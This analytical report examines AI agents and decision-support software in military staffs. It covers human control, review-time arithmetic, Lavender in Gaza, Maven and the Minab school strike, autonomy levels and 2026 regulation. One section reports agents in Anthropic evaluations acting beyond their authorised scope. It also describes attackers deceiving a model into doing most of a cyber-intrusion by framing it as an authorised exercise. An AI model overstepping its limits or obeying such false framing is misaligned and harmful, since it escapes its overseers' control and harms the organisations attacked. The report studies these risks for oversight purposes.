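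The NATO working group's conditions for meaningful human control also include time, understanding and freedom of choice. The consequences of refusing need separate attention because officers work in a hierarchy. A captain who doubts a recommendation may have the knowledge, the time and another plan but still approve it because a general is waiting.

An agent that filters options can remove a good one without the officer knowing. Suppose it finds twelve ways to get a brigade across a river but shows her only three. It rejected one of the others because its map lists a bridge as too weak, although engineers reinforced that bridge last month. The officer can compare the three plans carefully, but she can't choose the plan that uses the bridge because she doesn't know it exists.

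Ranking can settle a choice in advance even when officers can see every option. For example, an agent might score two plans out of ten on speed and on protecting civilians. Plan A gets 9 for speed and 4 for protecting civilians, while Plan B gets 6 and 8. If speed counts for 70 percent of the total, A wins by 7.5 to 6.6. If the two criteria count equally, B wins by 7 to 6.5. Plan A comes first whenever speed counts for more than about 57 percent. Whoever set the weights made much of the decision, and an officer who sees only the order of the list can't tell that it depended on them.

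A default determines what happens if nobody acts. If a plan goes ahead unless someone objects within ten minutes, an officer who spends those minutes on the radio approves it by default.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe the combined result as a shift from decision-maker to supervisor, with the human keeping formal authority. They also point out that commanders may learn the effects of an operation through the same data systems that recommended it, so a mistaken picture can appear to be confirmed. They call the effects on people's thinking "measurable" but report no measurements.

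Human staffs also frame options for commanders. A chief of staff decides which three plans reach the commander, and a major knows how to make the one he likes look best. But the commander can ask the major why he dropped the fourth plan, and she may know that he always prefers the fast option. An agent can keep a complete record of the options it discarded, which few majors do, but this helps only if the officer can open the record and has time to read it.

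### The arithmetic of review

The time a reviewer has for each recommendation depends on how many arrive. In a hypothetical headquarters, ten reviewers working a 12-hour shift have 10 × 12 × 60 = 7,200 minutes between them.

| Recommendations in the shift | Time for each | Share that could get a 30-minute check | Reviews that one 30-minute objection displaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 24% | About 4 |
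| 10,000 | 43 seconds | 2.4% | About 42 |

A reviewer with seven minutes can read a short file and look at a picture, but one with 43 seconds can do little more than confirm that the entry is complete. The calculation overstates the time available because it leaves out meals and breaks and assumes that only one person looks at each recommendation.

The last column concerns freedom to refuse. A reviewer who writes up a doubt leaves her colleagues with more work, and at the higher volume writing up one doubt takes as long as 42 approvals. This extra work acts as a penalty for raising doubts, even if nobody threatens her.

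Staffs can respond by sorting the work. With 1,000 recommendations, the reviewers could spend two minutes on each of 900 routine ones and still have 54 minutes for each of the 100 hardest. With 10,000, giving the hardest 100 the same 54 minutes would leave 11 seconds for each of the others. Sorting also shifts the problem to whoever picks the hard cases. If the agent picks them based on its own confidence, it will put a target with a tidy but outdated record in the routine group.

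The war with Iran shows that volumes of this order are realistic. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That averages about 433 a day over 30 days, which would have given the invented team nearly 17 minutes for each. The real review times are unknown. Several people handle each target, planners had prepared many of the first day's targets beforehand, and a count of strikes excludes rejected recommendations.

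Staff numbers may matter as much as the number of targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which roughly twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each of the twenty would have been responsible for about a hundred times as many as each person in the earlier cell.

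Even if reviewers had unlimited time to check whether each target is valid, the agent's list would give nobody a reason to ask whether striking more targets will help to win. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official who was also a witness at the September hearing, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His remark is an opinion about strategy, but it raises the option of striking fewer targets, which no ranking of targets can include.

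### Agency, law and moral skill

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) that people and software share the thinking, so the capacity to choose and act arises from how they work together. She calls this distributed agency, and thinks it is therefore a mistake to ask whether the human or the machine decides. She places distributed agency on a spectrum. An analyst who has software sort reports and then names a target herself is closer to the human end than one who picks a target from the software's list. A headquarters contains many such arrangements, and the output of one may feed the next, so several small shifts towards the machine can leave people with little room to choose.

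Bode also criticises the popular rule of giving machines the tasks they do best and leaving the rest to people. The rule is based on each having fixed strengths, but dividing the work this way creates new weaknesses, such as the poor vigilance that Bainbridge described. A person at the end of the process may then be "ornamental" and still take the blame when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

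Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, fear the opposite for political and military leaders who decide whether to start a war. If leaders imagine that an AI system reasons and bears responsibility as a person does, they can excuse themselves from moral responsibility. Both could happen in one campaign if the reviewer who had 43 seconds had to answer for the strike while the leader who demanded 10,000 targets blamed the software.

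Bode's account explains how framing works, but it doesn't establish when an officer is no longer the one deciding. A paper map also shapes what a commander considers, but nobody would say the commander shares command with it. She says the limit depends on context and suggests that a shift towards the machine is less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. This distinction is a reasonable start, but the two tasks can be hard to separate. The models that wrote mission analysis briefs were supposedly processing documents, but they also had to judge which tasks an order implied.

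Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, two legal scholars whose work Bode uses, start from the duties the law of war places on people. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Dorsey and Bo argue that an officer who has only seconds can't assess a target critically. Kahn and colleagues count them among the scholars who warn that decision-support systems may turn operators into passive recipients of a machine's output.

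The law requires "feasible" checks but sets no number of minutes. A crew under missile attack can reasonably check less than a staff planning a war weeks ahead, so the legal argument is most convincing against an army that sets its own pace. A headquarters that accepts 10,000 recommendations and assigns ten reviewers has chosen the 43 seconds itself. Its lawyers could answer that a slower campaign gives the enemy time to shoot back, and the law does let commanders weigh military needs. They would find it harder to explain why the headquarters didn't assign more reviewers.

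The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, takes a similar position. It accepts that software can help people apply the law, for instance by showing where civilians are, but insists that people must make the legal judgements and have enough time to do so. This doesn't rule out using agents in a staff, but it is an argument against a process in which an agent drafts the legal reasoning and a lawyer merely signs it.

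The philosopher Shannon Vallor, following Aristotle, holds that people learn moral judgement much as they learn a craft, by making many judgements and living with the results. She worries that soldiers who leave such judgements to machines may lose the skill or never acquire it. She doesn't think this is inevitable, because technology can also give people better opportunities to practise.

No one has measured moral skill in a staff before and after it adopted agents. A loss of moral skill would also be harder to detect than a loss of planning skill. A wrong travel time becomes obvious when the column arrives late, but officers disagree about how many civilian deaths a target is worth, so a tester has no agreed answer to mark against. Vallor's argument is weaker where officers had little moral practice to begin with. Someone who approves strikes from a screen and never learns who died develops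 little moral skill, whether an agent or a captain wrote the target list.

### The case for relying on machines

People also make terrible decisions without AI. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians because of a mistaken identification. Analysts had followed the car for about eight hours, far longer than the reviewers in the example had, but the extra time didn't prevent the mistake. Agents should be compared with the officers an army actually has, though critics sometimes compare them with an ideal officer who is rested, informed and fair.

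That comparison needs figures for civilian harm with and without AI, which are scarce. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced harm to civilians in Somalia. According to its headline, harm increased when the United States introduced AI to its targeting there. The timing doesn't prove that the software caused the increase, but the finding counts against assuming that AI makes strikes more careful.

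People should sometimes let a machine act without intervening. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells not to touch the control stick while a catapult launches them from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and a correction by hand makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible. But a staff that picks targets has none of the advantages of a launch, which is a narrow task that crews have repeated many thousands of times and whose success or failure everyone can see within seconds.

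Kahn and Bode both think that a human in the loop can give a false sense of security. Bode infers that armies must protect people's room to exercise judgement. Kahn infers that they should stop treating a human presence as the safeguard and rely on testing, training and clear responsibility, even where that means less direct control. They disagree least about tasks like the catapult launch and most about decisions whose quality nobody can measure.

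Kahn also argues that agents can free officers for more important choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law. The 101st Airborne's brigade spent some of the time it saved on wargaming. But if an agent halves the work behind each recommendation, a headquarters can either let its officers think for twice as long or ask them for twice as many decisions, and a commander in a hurry will be tempted to ask for more decisions.

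Commanders also set the thresholds at which software puts a name or a building on the list. Suppose a program estimates how likely each person is to belong to an armed group. With a strict threshold, it lists 1,000 people, 5 percent of them wrongly. With a looser one, it lists 5,000, 15 percent of them wrongly.

| Threshold | People listed | Wrongly listed | Still listed if reviewers catch half the errors |
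|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 50 | 25 |
| Loose | 5,000 | 750 | 375 |

In this invented case, the loose threshold with a fairly good review leaves far more innocent people on the list than the strict threshold with no review. The commander who chose the loose threshold had much more influence than any reviewer, so it is right to hold her responsible and misleading to blame the software. But her choice also has to meet the four conditions. She needs to know that 15 percent of the names are wrong, which is very hard for anyone to find out during a war.

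### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's use of both systems in Gaza is well established. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites as targets, while Lavender deals with people. The serious allegations concern how officers used Lavender, and most come from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that a sample check had found about 10 percent of the names to be wrong, and that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

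If those figures were right, ten reviewers could have gone through the whole list in less than two 12-hour shifts (37,000 × 20 seconds is about 206 hours), and about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. No officer could form her own view of a stranger's life in 20 seconds. The figures don't show how many of these people Israel attacked.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If Kahn and colleagues are right to doubt the reports of hasty review, commanders made the real decision when they set the confidence levels, as in the example of the two thresholds. That decision could still have been a bad one, since a loose threshold can do as much harm as a hasty review.

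Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected could settle the dispute about review times, but Israel hasn't published any. The army has said its aim with Gospel is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A high rate of agreement would prove little, because it could result from excellent software or from analysts approving whatever they see.

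### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other reports count at least 156 dead (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026) and at least 175 (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*).

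The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures suggest that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site. Planners fed that entry into Maven with many others, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

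Much of this account comes from unnamed officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg, so some of the claims about AI have much stronger support than others.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI tools in the campaign | Public statement by the head of US Central Command | Established |
| An American strike hit the school | Preliminary Pentagon inquiry, which NPR confirmed; no public admission | Well supported |
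| The targeting database wrongly listed the site as military | Unnamed officials; satellite pictures show a school | Well supported |
| Maven recommended the site for the first day | Unnamed officials | Reported |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials | Reported |
| Maven malfunctioned | None published; Palantir denies any fault | Unsupported |
| AI chose by itself to attack the school | None published | Unsupported |

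The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the last point explicitly and notes that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, says humans keep final authority over what to attack and when. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* reports that David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) had already reported in March that former military officials blamed humans, not AI, because people had supplied Maven with stale data.

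These statements do not rule out the charge that staff relied too much on the software, because a person can give the final order while knowing almost nothing about the target except what the screen shows. The officials' account suggests that at least two of the four conditions were weak at Minab. The officer who approved the target may never have seen the analyst's note from 2019, and the demand for an overwhelming first strike had left everyone less time. Staffs used to need hours to prepare a list of targets, but with Maven it took several minutes.

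The officials told Bloomberg that some staff expected Maven to warn them about old or contradictory intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. If the officials are right, the staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the intelligence. That is an error of omission caused by automation bias, and the framing made it easy because old and new records can look alike on a list.

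Maven may have framed the legal review as well as the target list. Military Times reported that it uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. If so, the lawyers would also see the agent's draft before forming their own view. No public evidence shows what Claude did with the Minab entry. The same article cites Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 percent. That figure is worrying, but it has little to do with this strike, because the known error was a label in a database and not a misread picture.

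The strike might have happened without Maven, since a staff working by hand would have drawn on the same database and might have made the same mistake. But working through a list by hand takes hours, which gives an imagery specialist more chances to look at a recent picture of the site. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times reported that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the public pictures, because images of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls had stood for two years and the playground for at least one. Either the images were older or poorer than reported, or they did show a school and nobody recognised it. If nobody recognised it, more time to look could have mattered more than newer data.

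The Pentagon had also removed people whose job was to raise such doubts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the error. The cuts were a human decision unrelated to software, and they make it harder to isolate Maven's contribution.

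After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some inconsistencies. This supports the defenders of AI, since a program can compare thousands of old records with new pictures and people can't. But it also gives officers more reason to expect a warning from Maven, so they are more tempted to treat the absence of one as proof that a target is sound.

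United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this lapse "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment, and an administration official said the United States does not target civilians. The finding concerns the duty Dorsey and Bo stress, and it applies whether a person, a program or both put the school on the list.

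The Pentagon's report could show who looked at the entry, for how long, and whether anyone hesitated. Officials described it as all but complete for months, but advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it back until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the department to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. In October, the department maintained that the investigation was still under way.

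## How much authority may an agent hold, and who sets it?

According to US Central Command, software could recommend targets in the war with Iran, but only people could decide to attack them. Armed forces have to set a similar limit for every task they give an agent, including the many that don't directly kill anyone, such as sorting reports or moving fuel.

### A setting for each task

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that a machine's autonomy isn't a single quantity. They divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. For decisions they used a ten-level scale, which runs roughly as follows:

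1. The computer gives no help.
2. It shows the human all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts and then tells the human.
8. It acts and tells the human only if asked.
9. It acts and tells the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

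"In the loop" corresponds to level 5. "On the loop" covers levels 6 and 7, but at level 7 the human learns of an action too late to veto it.

Suppose a brigade has a logistics agent that may reroute fuel but may not cancel a delivery.

| Function | Rerouting a convoy | Cancelling a delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Reads fuel levels, road reports and convoy positions without asking | The same |
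| Analysing | Works out when each battalion will run dry and which roads are open | The same |
| Deciding | Chooses the new road | May only recommend cancellation |
| Acting | Sends the route to the drivers, then tells the transport officer | A supply officer gives the order |

The agent is at level 7 for rerouting and level 4 for cancelling, although it uses the same data for both. Calling the agent as a whole "highly autonomous" or "supervised" would misdescribe one of the two tasks.

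The limit on this agent is also weak, because the agent can effectively cancel a delivery using only its power to reroute. Suppose a battalion has fuel for eight hours and the convoy is three hours away. As reports of enemy drones come in, the agent moves the convoy to a safer road three times, adding two hours each time. The fuel now arrives after nine hours, an hour after the tanks have stopped.

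A better rule would limit the effect of the agent's actions, such as by requiring that fuel arrive at least an hour before the battalion runs out. The agent could then make the first two changes by itself, since the convoy would still arrive after seven hours, but would need approval for the third. This rule still depends on the agent's estimate that the battalion has eight hours of fuel left. If the battalion is burning fuel faster than it has reported, its tanks can run out before the convoy arrives even if the agent stays within its authority.

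Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to consider first how a given level of automation would affect the people involved, including their workload, awareness of the situation and skills. Designers should then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They were more willing to automate information gathering and analysis than risky decisions. Military staffs need to apply this advice with some care, because an agent that analyses information with little supervision can determine which options an officer sees.

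### Changing the setting during a mission

The level of authority that suits an agent on a quiet day may be wrong during an attack. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that if people make only the final decision, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave little to decide, but if people approve every step, they lose the speed that made the software attractive. The article proposes writing human preferences, such as the commander's intent, into the software itself. *Synthesized Command & Control* presents this idea as a framework called SYNTHComm, in which limits apply continuously as conditions change, so that control doesn't depend on a person stepping in at certain moments.

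Somebody still has to turn the intent into limits that a program can apply. "Keep the tanks moving" is enough for a good transport officer, but the fuel agent needs explicit settings for how late a delivery may be, how much risk a convoy may run and which battalion goes short first. The person who enters those settings exercises a good deal of the commander's authority. Annett and Giordano argue more generally that as systems become more autonomous, human authority moves from the moment of action to design, programming and authorisation, and spreads across so many people that it becomes harder to say who was responsible for what.

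Burak Oktenli, a researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, would make an agent's authority depend on the stakes. It could act alone when a mistake would be minor and reversible, as in collecting more sensor data, but a strike near civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. If approval didn't arrive in time, the agent would abort. It would also hand a decision back to a human when its inputs became less trustworthy.

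Aborting is a sensible default for a strike, because a commander can usually attack later but can't undo an attack. In staff work, doing nothing can be dangerous. A fuel convoy that stops on an open road to wait for approval is an easy target, and the tanks ahead of it are running out of fuel. A safer default there might be to continue with the last plan a person approved. A staff would therefore have to choose both the default and the level of autonomy for each task.

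Oktenli reports no test of his design, and the abstract of *Synthesized Command & Control* mentions no test of SYNTHComm. Psychologists have tested the broader idea of changing a machine's level of help during a task, which they call adaptive automation. In simulated tasks such as controlling air traffic or supervising several drones, it sometimes reduced workload or helped people notice changes. But those systems switched a well-defined aid on or off, which is much easier than applying a commander's intent to a situation nobody foresaw.

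### Army Cyber Command's board

Army Cyber Command uses a slower method to set autonomy, one that doesn't require the software to judge its own limits. Its agents hold human work roles and check in daily. Soldiers watch them do routine tasks, and the governance board then decides whether a task may be done unsupervised. Lieutenant General Eubank said this happens "daily and weekly inside of the headquarters", according to Ceder. A human was still in the loop for all work in October 2026, so the board had apparently not yet approved any task for unsupervised work.

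Deciding an agent's authority task by task makes sense. Superiors can usually assume that a human analyst who handles the hard parts of a job will also manage the easy parts. The METR results showed that this assumption fails for agents, so a work role is a poor basis for giving them authority, even if it is a convenient way to organise them.

Ceder's account doesn't include the board's criteria, which matter a great deal because an agent can pass a short trial and still make many serious mistakes in use. Suppose soldiers watch an agent sort 100 network records and it makes no serious mistakes. An agent with a 3 percent error rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing this (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the board could be fairly confident that this agent's rate is lower. But an agent with a 1 percent error rate would have a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰), and if the board released it to sort 10,000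 records a day, it would make about 100 serious mistakes daily. For the board to be equally confident of an error rate below 0.1 percent, the soldiers would have to watch the agent sort about 3,000 records without a serious mistake.

The calculation assumes that future records resemble those the soldiers watched and that the agent stays the same. An attacker will try to make the records different, and a new version of the model would require a new trial.

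A board also can't review every agent. Earlier in 2026, Pentagon staff had already created some 100,000 of them on GenAI.mil. Spending an hour on each would take about 50 people a full year. Most of those agents probably only look things up and don't need a board's review, but somebody has to identify the few that can change a record or send an order.

### Can a commander give an agent a mission?

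US officers already have a theory of delegation called mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. A captain ordered to hold a bridge until a column crosses may leave early if the column turns back, because she knows she was holding it for the column. According to Army doctrine quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, mission command requires competent people who work in "mutual trust and shared understanding".

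Nichols wants to command agents in the same way. He judges a subordinate by whether it can carry out the commander's intent after losing contact. An agent that runs in a vendor's distant data centre fails this test because an enemy can cut the link, so he wants units to run models on hardware they control. He argues that agents make the burden of command heavier because they can't share responsibility as people do. The commander must answer even for tasks that one agent gave to another and no human wrote.

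Nichols proposes starting with half a dozen officers, each leading a unit of ten people and many agents for a year. Each unit would include a lawyer and a technical officer who certifies the agents. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not carry out physical attacks. They would record every model version, order and human intervention. Nichols would also have the Pentagon count its agents as it counts other forces, including how many further agents they create and how many tasks they issue by themselves. Those counts would be useful even to officers who reject the rest of his argument, because they would show how much agents do under a commander's authority without her involvement.

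Wilcox and Metcalf reply, in effect, that mission command can't work without people on both sides. In their view, a good commander has an emotional bond with her troops, through which she knows what they can do and what she may ask of them. Good staff officers "own" a problem, treating it as if the outcome will affect them personally, because their commander will act on their advice and soldiers' lives will depend on it. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that AI can help with what doctrine calls the science of control, such as procedures and information systems, but they reserve for humans the art of command, which includes judgement and the ability to inspire people.

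They also ask what happens when a subordinate's initiative requires resources from a neighbouring unit or replaces the original goal with a new one, a question they take from the historian Lawrence Freedman. The fuel agent could face this problem on its first day. The quickest way to keep one battalion moving may be to send it a convoy meant for another, and an order that lets the agent "reroute fuel" doesn't clearly forbid this. A transport officer would probably ring the other battalion first, because she knows its commander has plans too and that she will have to explain herself to him.

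The two sides mean partly different things by trust. Trusting a subordinate includes expecting her to do the job well and believing that she cares about the result and will answer for it. A long record of good work can justify the expectation for an agent as well as for a person, but no record can establish that software cares or will answer for the result. Competence is probably enough for choosing a convoy's road, but when the choice is which battalion runs out of fuel, a commander has good reason to want it made by somebody who will have to face the soldiers afterwards.

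Neither side has tested its claim. Nichols's agents search for underpriced computer hardware, and he loses only money when they fail. Wilcox and Metcalf's wargames used a model that gave advice, so the results can't show how an agent behaves when it acts on a commander's intent. Both sides agree that the commander remains responsible.

### When agents exceed their authority

AI developers found in 2026 that their most capable agents sometimes acted outside their authorised scope. Nichols cites three evaluations by Anthropic that caused real-world incidents. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it to them.

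These agents worked from an order that contained a false statement, as orders in war often do. A commander bases her intent on what she believes at the time, and she relies on her subordinates to notice when the facts have changed and to stop or ask. An agent that doesn't notice, or that notices and carries on, can do serious harm while following its instructions exactly. Nichols takes the incidents as an argument for proper command, because commanders plan for uncertainty and define in advance when a mission should stop. But a stopping condition helps only if the agent recognises that it has been met.

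An enemy can also give an agent false information. Oktenli describes a cyberattack, disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers presented the operation to an AI model as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations, and people intervened at only a few points. A human subordinate can be deceived too, but a deception that works on one agent may work on every agent that uses the same model.

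Oktenli concludes that the final check on an agent's authority should sit outside the model, where nobody can persuade the check to make an exception. For the fuel agent, this could mean that the supply system accepts its route changes but not its cancellations. This barrier is much more reliable than a written instruction to the agent, but it can block only the actions its designers anticipated. It wouldn't have stopped the three permitted reroutes that left the tanks without fuel. To prevent that kind of harm, the commander still depends on the agent understanding her purpose, so she should rely on her intent alone only where she could find and fix a mistake in time.

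### The rules in December 2026

Governments have written much more about autonomous weapons than about AI agents on military staffs. In the table, "planning agent" means an agent that analyses information, drafts plans or proposes options.

| Instrument | What it binds | Does it reach planning agents? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, updated 2023) | Design, testing and use of autonomous weapons | No |
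| US presidential memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies | Yes, in general terms; it orders detailed rules |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | The whole department | Yes, but mainly to speed up their adoption |
| Pentagon memo on responsible AI (2021) | AI projects across the department, as guidance | Yes, loosely |
| US joint targeting doctrine (revised April 2026) | Staffs that choose targets | Yes, for targeting |
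| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon, by law | Indirectly, through the assessment of models |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | The Ministry of Defence and the armed forces | Yes |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | Member states, as a political commitment | Yes, in general terms |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies and public bodies | No, if the use is exclusively military |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | No |
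| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI (2024) | Nobody, legally | Yes, as a subject for discussion |

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), is the best known of these. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is not the same as requiring a human in the loop. Annett and Giordano write that it mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems, while Nichols points out that it expressly excludes cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons. The directive's full title, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, supports Nichols. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) observes that there is no agreement on what the directive's central term, "autonomous weapons", means.

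The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the update was due on 3 September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as the centre of Washington's debate over military AI.

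The memorandum also orders a policy, also within 90 days, for governing AI in national security systems in general. This clause has drawn less notice but may matter more for staffs, because the policy should cover a planning agent on a classified network. The memorandum promises a classified annex as well, so some rules for such agents may be secret.

The 2021 memo on responsible AI already covers software that supports decisions, but it has little force. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the findings. Most teams had at least begun to follow the memo's six tenets, but four of the ten officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the tenets. Three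 didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the memo is "not a department instruction". Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

The doctrine for choosing targets does cover staff work, and it is moving towards more machine autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. In the new text, humans initiate actions in current practice, but AI may initiate them in future systems while humans monitor. The text adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without providing any. The passage comes from a chapter on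 the future, so it doesn't authorise anyone to remove human approval now, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official didn't define "critical", so a staff could reasonably argue that the first sorting of 10,000 possible targets doesn't qualify.

Congress has done less. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways to assess AI models and to set up senior oversight of advanced systems. As of mid-November, Congress had yet to negotiate and pass the 2027 act (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). The Senate committee's version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The Pentagon is already planning its own Autonomous Warfare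 Command, which should begin work by October 2027. But the mission set out in the planning memo covers "unmanned capabilities", meaning drones and other robots, and not the software that helps to write their orders (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

Britain comes closest to a general rule. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, applies throughout defence and makes named people responsible for AI risks, so it covers planning agents as well as drones. NATO's principles also cover all military uses of AI and include accountability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off, but each member decides what these mean for an agent that drafts a supply plan. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model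 to armies and hospitals still has duties for its civilian product, but the Act doesn't regulate how a European army uses an agent built on that model.

The most prominent international talks are narrower still. They concern the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports from Reuters. Decisions require consensus, so any one country could have blocked it. The General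 Assembly's 2024 resolution asked states for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, but it creates no duties.

### The gap between weapons and staff work

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. A drone that picks and attacks a single truck by itself therefore falls under the proposed rules. An agent that puts a thousand buildings on a target list does not, if a person approves each one before launch. That approval keeps the system outside the definition even if the person has only seconds for each building, so an army could avoid the rules by keeping a human approver and would have no reason under them to give that person enough time to check each target.

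Other kinds of staff work have even fewer specific rules, except for software development. Since September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has required developers to treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. Developers must also record which model and version they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. None of the American rules in the table sets such specific requirements for an operation order, so the supply officer's agent could face stricter conditions for changing a few lines of code than for drafting her convoy plan.

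There are good reasons not to apply weapons rules to every agent. Most agents do harmless work, and a senior review for software that formats an annex would waste time. Commanders have always decided how their own staffs work. The law of war also already places duties on those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out. But it governs the attack and doesn't specify how much of the planning an agent may do unsupervised.

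The United States lets commanders decide how much authority an agent may hold. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, NSPM-11 makes the military chain of command, not an outside regulator, accountable for AI. The memo also requires the government to ensure that no company can, without official approval, disable or materially change a system that troops depend on. This is meant to keep vendors from setting the limits, but any unit that buys a finished model also gets its maker's decisions about what the model will refuse to do.

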